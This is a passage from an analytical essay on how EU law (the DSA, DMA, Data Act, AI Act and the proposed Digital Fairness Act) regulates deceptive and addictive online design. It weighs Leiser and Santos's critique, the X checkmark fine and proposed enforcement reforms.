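Enforcement of that test has started slowly. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a national market surveillance authority, and member states were supposed to designate these authorities by 2 August 2025. Only eight member states had told the Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in a Chinese news report, 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Rossi and Parkin also note that there is no case law under the AI Act, which leaves much of it open to interpretation.

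Leiser seems to have become less optimistic about the newer laws since the joint article. His 2025 book examines the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act and, according to the summary on deceptive.design, explains how they "fail to address deceptive design practices".

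## Bans on deceptive interfaces, from the Digital Services Act to the Digital Fairness Act

The DSA, one of the laws Leiser criticises in his 2025 book, explicitly bans deceptive interfaces. Article 25(1) forbids online platforms from designing, organising or operating an interface that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise "materially distorts or impairs" their ability to make free and informed decisions.

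Leiser and Santos raised several objections to this article in 2024. The DSA does not define manipulation or the other kinds of influence it mentions, so designers and regulators may understand them differently. It does not say whether to judge a design by its effect on an average user or a vulnerable one. The article binds only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which store information for their users and spread it to the public. A shop that sells its own goods on its own website is not a platform, so it can run a false countdown without breaching Article 25. Leiser and Santos also thought the wording was aimed at graphical screens and missed voice assistants, virtual reality and personalised hyper-nudges.

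Santos has since worked on the missing detail. In 2026 she, Ahuja, Gunawan and Bielova mapped 59 dark patterns onto Article 25.

### Does "interface" mean the screen?

The objection about screens is weaker than the others, because the DSA defines an online interface as "any software", including websites and apps. Leiser and Santos reproduce this definition in a footnote but base their objection on the words "design, organise, or operate". In a 2025 report on how the DSA fits with other EU laws, the European Commission concluded instead that the same three verbs could cover "dynamic dark patterns".

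A recommendation algorithm is software, so read literally, the ban already covers it. A court could still disagree, because the definition's examples are all things that people open and use, and software that runs unseen on a company's server is not an interface in the ordinary sense. Leiser and Santos suggest that judges could treat algorithms as "functionalities" of an interface, a word from the DSA's recitals. Because the definition begins with "any software", judges would need less creativity for this than Leiser and Santos suppose.

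The ban's limit to platforms is probably the bigger obstacle to applying it to voice assistants. An assistant runs on software, but one that only answers questions does not obviously store information for its users and spread it to the public, as a platform does.

The DSA can also reach system architecture through provisions that are not limited to interfaces. Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services create for society, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The recitals mention interface designs that may stimulate behavioural addictions. Article 35 lets a company respond by changing the design, features or functioning of its service, "including online interfaces", which implies that the duty extends beyond interfaces. Unlike Article 9 of the AI Act, these duties can apply to an ordinary video feed if the platform is large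 enough.

Leiser and Santos discuss both articles but make little use of this possibility. The measures they suggest, such as clear disclosure and easy cancellation, mostly concern what users see. A regulator could also ask a platform to test whether its recommendation system keeps people watching longer than they intended.

### The exclusion in Article 25(2)

Article 25(2) exempts practices "covered by" the UCPD or the GDPR from the ban. This could exclude most dark patterns, since almost all known ones involve personal data or a trader dealing with a consumer. Leiser and Santos thought the DSA might still cover infinite scroll, autoplay, nagging and the manipulation of business users.

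How much Article 25 still applies to depends on what "covered" means. Santos took up this question again in 2026 with three co-authors, including Fabrizio Esposito and Cecilia Isola. Suppose an online marketplace uses one misleading pop-up to sell advertising to its sellers and another to sell insurance to its shoppers. If the UCPD covers every commercial practice aimed at consumers, fair or unfair, Article 25 protects the sellers but not the shoppers. If the UCPD covers only the practices it prohibits, Article 25 can also protect the shoppers, but only from designs that consumer law allows.

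Santos and her co-authors prefer the interpretation that leaves some protection for consumers. They point out that the UCPD describes its subject as unfair practices, and that the DSA is also supposed to protect consumers. But they doubt that this interpretation would achieve much in practice, because the UCPD's general test is so broad that it is hard to think of an interface that manipulates consumers and still passes it.

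This interpretation would also let a platform accused under the DSA defend itself by arguing that it had instead broken consumer law, which usually carries a lower maximum fine.

### The decision against X

The Commission did not deal with this question in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. On 5 December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for several breaches, including the design of its blue checkmark.

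When Leiser and Santos wrote about the case, the Commission had only opened proceedings. They described the suspected fault as false "social proof", persuading people by exaggerating how many others have made the same choice. Celebrities such as Stephen King and LeBron James had appeared to be paying for a checkmark when they were not. The Commission instead based its decision on the badge still implying that X had verified an account, although anyone could buy the badge without an identity check. This exposed users to impersonation.

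The badge was visible on screen, and anyone could find out how X awarded it by buying one, so the case offers little evidence on whether Article 25 applies to a hidden algorithm. But it suggests that the Commission will not let Article 25(2) prevent it from acting. Santos and her co-authors criticise the decision for not discussing the overlap with the UCPD and for taking all of X's users into account when setting the fine. That approach would be hard to defend if a court decided that the UCPD covers every practice aimed at consumers.

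### The DMA and the Data Act

The DMA and the Data Act ban similar designs without any such exclusion. Article 13(6) of the DMA forbids gatekeepers from making it unduly difficult for people to use the rights and choices the DMA gives them, for example by presenting options in a non-neutral way. One of those choices is whether to let the gatekeeper combine their personal data from different services.

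The Data Act gives people who use connected products, such as cars, a right to the data those products generate. Neither the companies that hold the data nor the third parties that receive it may manipulate users' choices about sharing it. Refusing or ending access must be as easy as granting it.

A gatekeeper that hides the option to refuse could breach the DMA, the GDPR and the UCPD at once. EU law normally lets compatible rules apply together, so Article 25(2) of the DSA is the exception. But the DMA and the Data Act protect only particular choices, so neither is a general ban on dark patterns.

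The table sets Leiser and Santos's view of each law beside the provision that best supports it.

| Law | What it covers, according to Leiser and Santos | What it could cover, in their view | Best support for covering system architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Interface and user experience | System architecture as well | Definition of an interface as "any software"; Articles 34 and 35 |
| DMA | Interface and user experience | System architecture as well | Ban on giving worse service to people who use their rights |
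| Data Act | Interface and user experience | System architecture as well | General duty not to make users' rights unduly difficult to exercise |
| AI Act | Potentially system architecture | Potentially system architecture | Ban on manipulation that does not mention an interface |

The DMA's ban on worse service is the clearest example. If a gatekeeper slowed down its service for people who refused to let it combine their data, it could breach Article 13(6) without showing them a misleading screen. Leiser and Santos mention this ban but focus on whether "user interface" includes the language a company uses and the wider user experience.

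### Four reforms

Santos and her co-authors argued in 2026 that the UCPD has better rules than the DSA but weaker enforcement. The DSA's ban, in Article 25, is 52 words long, while the UCPD has detailed articles on misleading and aggressive practices, a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, and more than 70 judgments from the EU's Court of Justice to guide authorities.

Their first priority is to repeal Article 25(2). They would then replace the separate ban in Article 25(1) with a power for the DSA's enforcers (the Commission and the national Digital Services Coordinators) to apply the UCPD and the GDPR to online platforms. The DSA's higher fines would apply, and the UCPD's protection would extend to platform users who are not consumers. They would also widen Article 25 to other intermediaries, such as search engines.

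The remaining reform would let the Commission add practices to the UCPD's blacklist, because the normal procedure is slow. For example, in 2017 the Commission responded to complaints that companies were selling products as identical across the EU although their composition differed between countries. The EU adopted a rule on this practice in 2019, without adding it to the blacklist, and gave member states until the end of 2021 to put the rule into national law.

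Santos seems to have more confidence in consumer law here than she and Leiser had in 2024. She and her new co-authors call the UCPD future-proof and say it already covers the known dark patterns. The two positions are compatible if the gap she and Leiser found for the darkest patterns was mainly in enforcement.

But giving the Commission these powers would not be simple. The UCPD is a directive, so the Commission would have to apply 27 national versions of it. It would also be an awkward enforcer of the GDPR, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to supervise data protection.

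### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The DFA would replace the national versions of the UCPD with a single regulation. The Commission proposed it on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions. It would apply 12 months after entering into force.

Article 10 would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) finds that its wording is much the same as that of Article 25 of the DSA but its scope is far wider, since it would bind every trader with an online interface. It would therefore cover a shop that shows a false countdown on its own website, which Article 25 does not cover because the shop is not a platform.

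The proposal also blacklists ten designs. They include fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways to refuse, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). The list in a leaked draft also included free trials that quietly turn into paid subscriptions (Euronews, *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows*, 2026). An authority would have to prove only that a company used such a design, not that it affected anyone's decisions.

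The Commission could add to this list through delegated acts, which it adopts under powers the legislature gives it. Companies may challenge such additions, because the EU treaties do not let the Commission change the essential elements of a law in this way.

Sibony and colleagues, who include Santos, Esposito and Isola, published their assessment on the day of the proposal. They welcome the move to a regulation and the use of delegated acts, but they want the Commission to be able to update the whole blacklist, not only the digital part. They call the title a misnomer because the DFA would also cover offline practices, and they suggest "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" instead. They see significant advances but have questions about the proposal's scope, coherence and ability to protect people.

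The proposal does not take up the reform that Santos and her co-authors considered most urgent. None of the three proposals in the package names the DSA among the laws it would amend, so Article 25(2) would stay. The European Commission also says that references to the UCPD in other laws must be read as references to the DFA. Article 25(2) would then exclude practices covered by the DFA, and because the DFA's ban is almost the same as the DSA's, Article 25 would apply to almost no practices affecting consumers.

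### Does the proposal answer the 2024 critique?

Users can see the blacklisted designs described so far, or an investigator can find them by using the service. Leiser and Santos already thought the older laws dealt sufficiently with such patterns. The blacklist should make cases against these patterns easier to win, but it does little about the darkest ones.

Article 10 still refers to interfaces. Six months before the European Commission published the DFA, a policy brief on the DSA Observatory website recommended a broader term, "digital commercial practices", to cover every influence and interaction consumers encounter online. The narrower wording matters less in the DFA than in the DSA, though, because the DFA keeps the UCPD's general ban on unfair practices. An authority could use that ban against a manipulative algorithm even if a court decided the algorithm was not part of an interface.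 Article 29 also bans any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, including interface design.

The rules on personalisation come closer to covering what Leiser and Santos call the darkest patterns. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if it uses sensitive personal data or if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. Article 13 would ban some harmful personalised prices for minors and vulnerable consumers. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment also included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves this out. That general ban would have come closest to prohibiting hyper-nudging.

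The knowledge requirement works poorly for systems that learn from data. An algorithm may detect that certain customers accept higher prices late at night without anyone at the company knowing that these customers are in financial trouble. Neither article requires the company to process more personal data to find out.

A wider definition of vulnerability could help in such cases. Article 5 of the DFA extends the AI Act's short list to any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal gives exhaustion and loneliness as examples of situational vulnerability. However, an authority may struggle to show that one tiring evening was grave enough.

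### Addictive design

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the DFA and the KIDS Act, another recent Commission proposal, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the DFA lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. Leiser and Santos had feared that existing law might not cover the first two. The DFA would make clear that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision, so consumer law could apply even when nobody buys anything.

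The remedy is more modest, as companies would mainly have to let users switch these features off. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital rights group EDRi, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves, and compares it to cookie banners. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in to such features. These respondents already favoured regulation, so the figure is weak evidence of what consumers in general want.

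Article 17 therefore goes further than Article 10 in the features it addresses, but it relies on a control in the interface. Switching off autoplay stops the next video from starting by itself without changing how the system chooses that video or what the company has learned about the viewer. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies could use the off switch as a defence against the general ban on manipulation, and wants the text to rule this out.

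### New rules or better enforcement

In response to the European Commission's proposal, three retail associations (Ecommerce Europe, EuroCommerce and Independent Retail Europe) called for effective enforcement and a focus on genuine gaps in the law. They want legislators to avoid unnecessary new burdens on businesses that already comply.

They have a point, since authorities have punished many dark patterns under existing general duties. Santos and her 2026 co-authors also thought effort would be better spent on enforcement than on working out what Article 25(2) leaves to the DSA. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing consumer law often prohibits deceptive design, but says it has not stopped the practices from spreading, because regulators have to prove unfairness through complex assessments. The blacklist would remove much of that work.

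Better enforcement also requires some new law. The Commission coordinates national consumer authorities but cannot enforce the rules itself, as Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) explains. The accompanying reform of the CPC Regulation would let the Commission investigate large cross-border cases and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but only under rules that apply directly across the EU. That is a good reason to convert the UCPD into a regulation, but it does not show that every new rule in the DFA is necessary.

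Fines could become much larger. The Commission could fine a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion up to €600 million. If €1 billion of that turnover came from the countries affected, EU law would still only require that national authorities in joint cases be able to impose a maximum fine of at least €40 million, or 4% of turnover in those countries. Companies from outside the EU would also have to appoint a legal representative in the EU to cooperate with authorities.

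The available estimates of harm do not settle the dispute. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at at least €7.9 billion a year. The Commission expects its measures to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time. This figure combines the effects of the new rules and the new enforcement powers, so it does not show how much enforcement alone could achieve.

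Data protection authorities would probably remain outside the new arrangement. The title of the proposed CPC Regulation limits it to cooperation between national authorities and the Commission on consumer protection laws. EDRi (2025) had argued for coordinated enforcement across different regulators, and the DFA would make such coordination more necessary. Article 12 uses the GDPR's definition of profiling and its categories of sensitive data, so the Commission and consumer authorities would have to interpret data protection law. They could decide that an advertising system uses sensitive data while a data protection authority decides that the same system does not.
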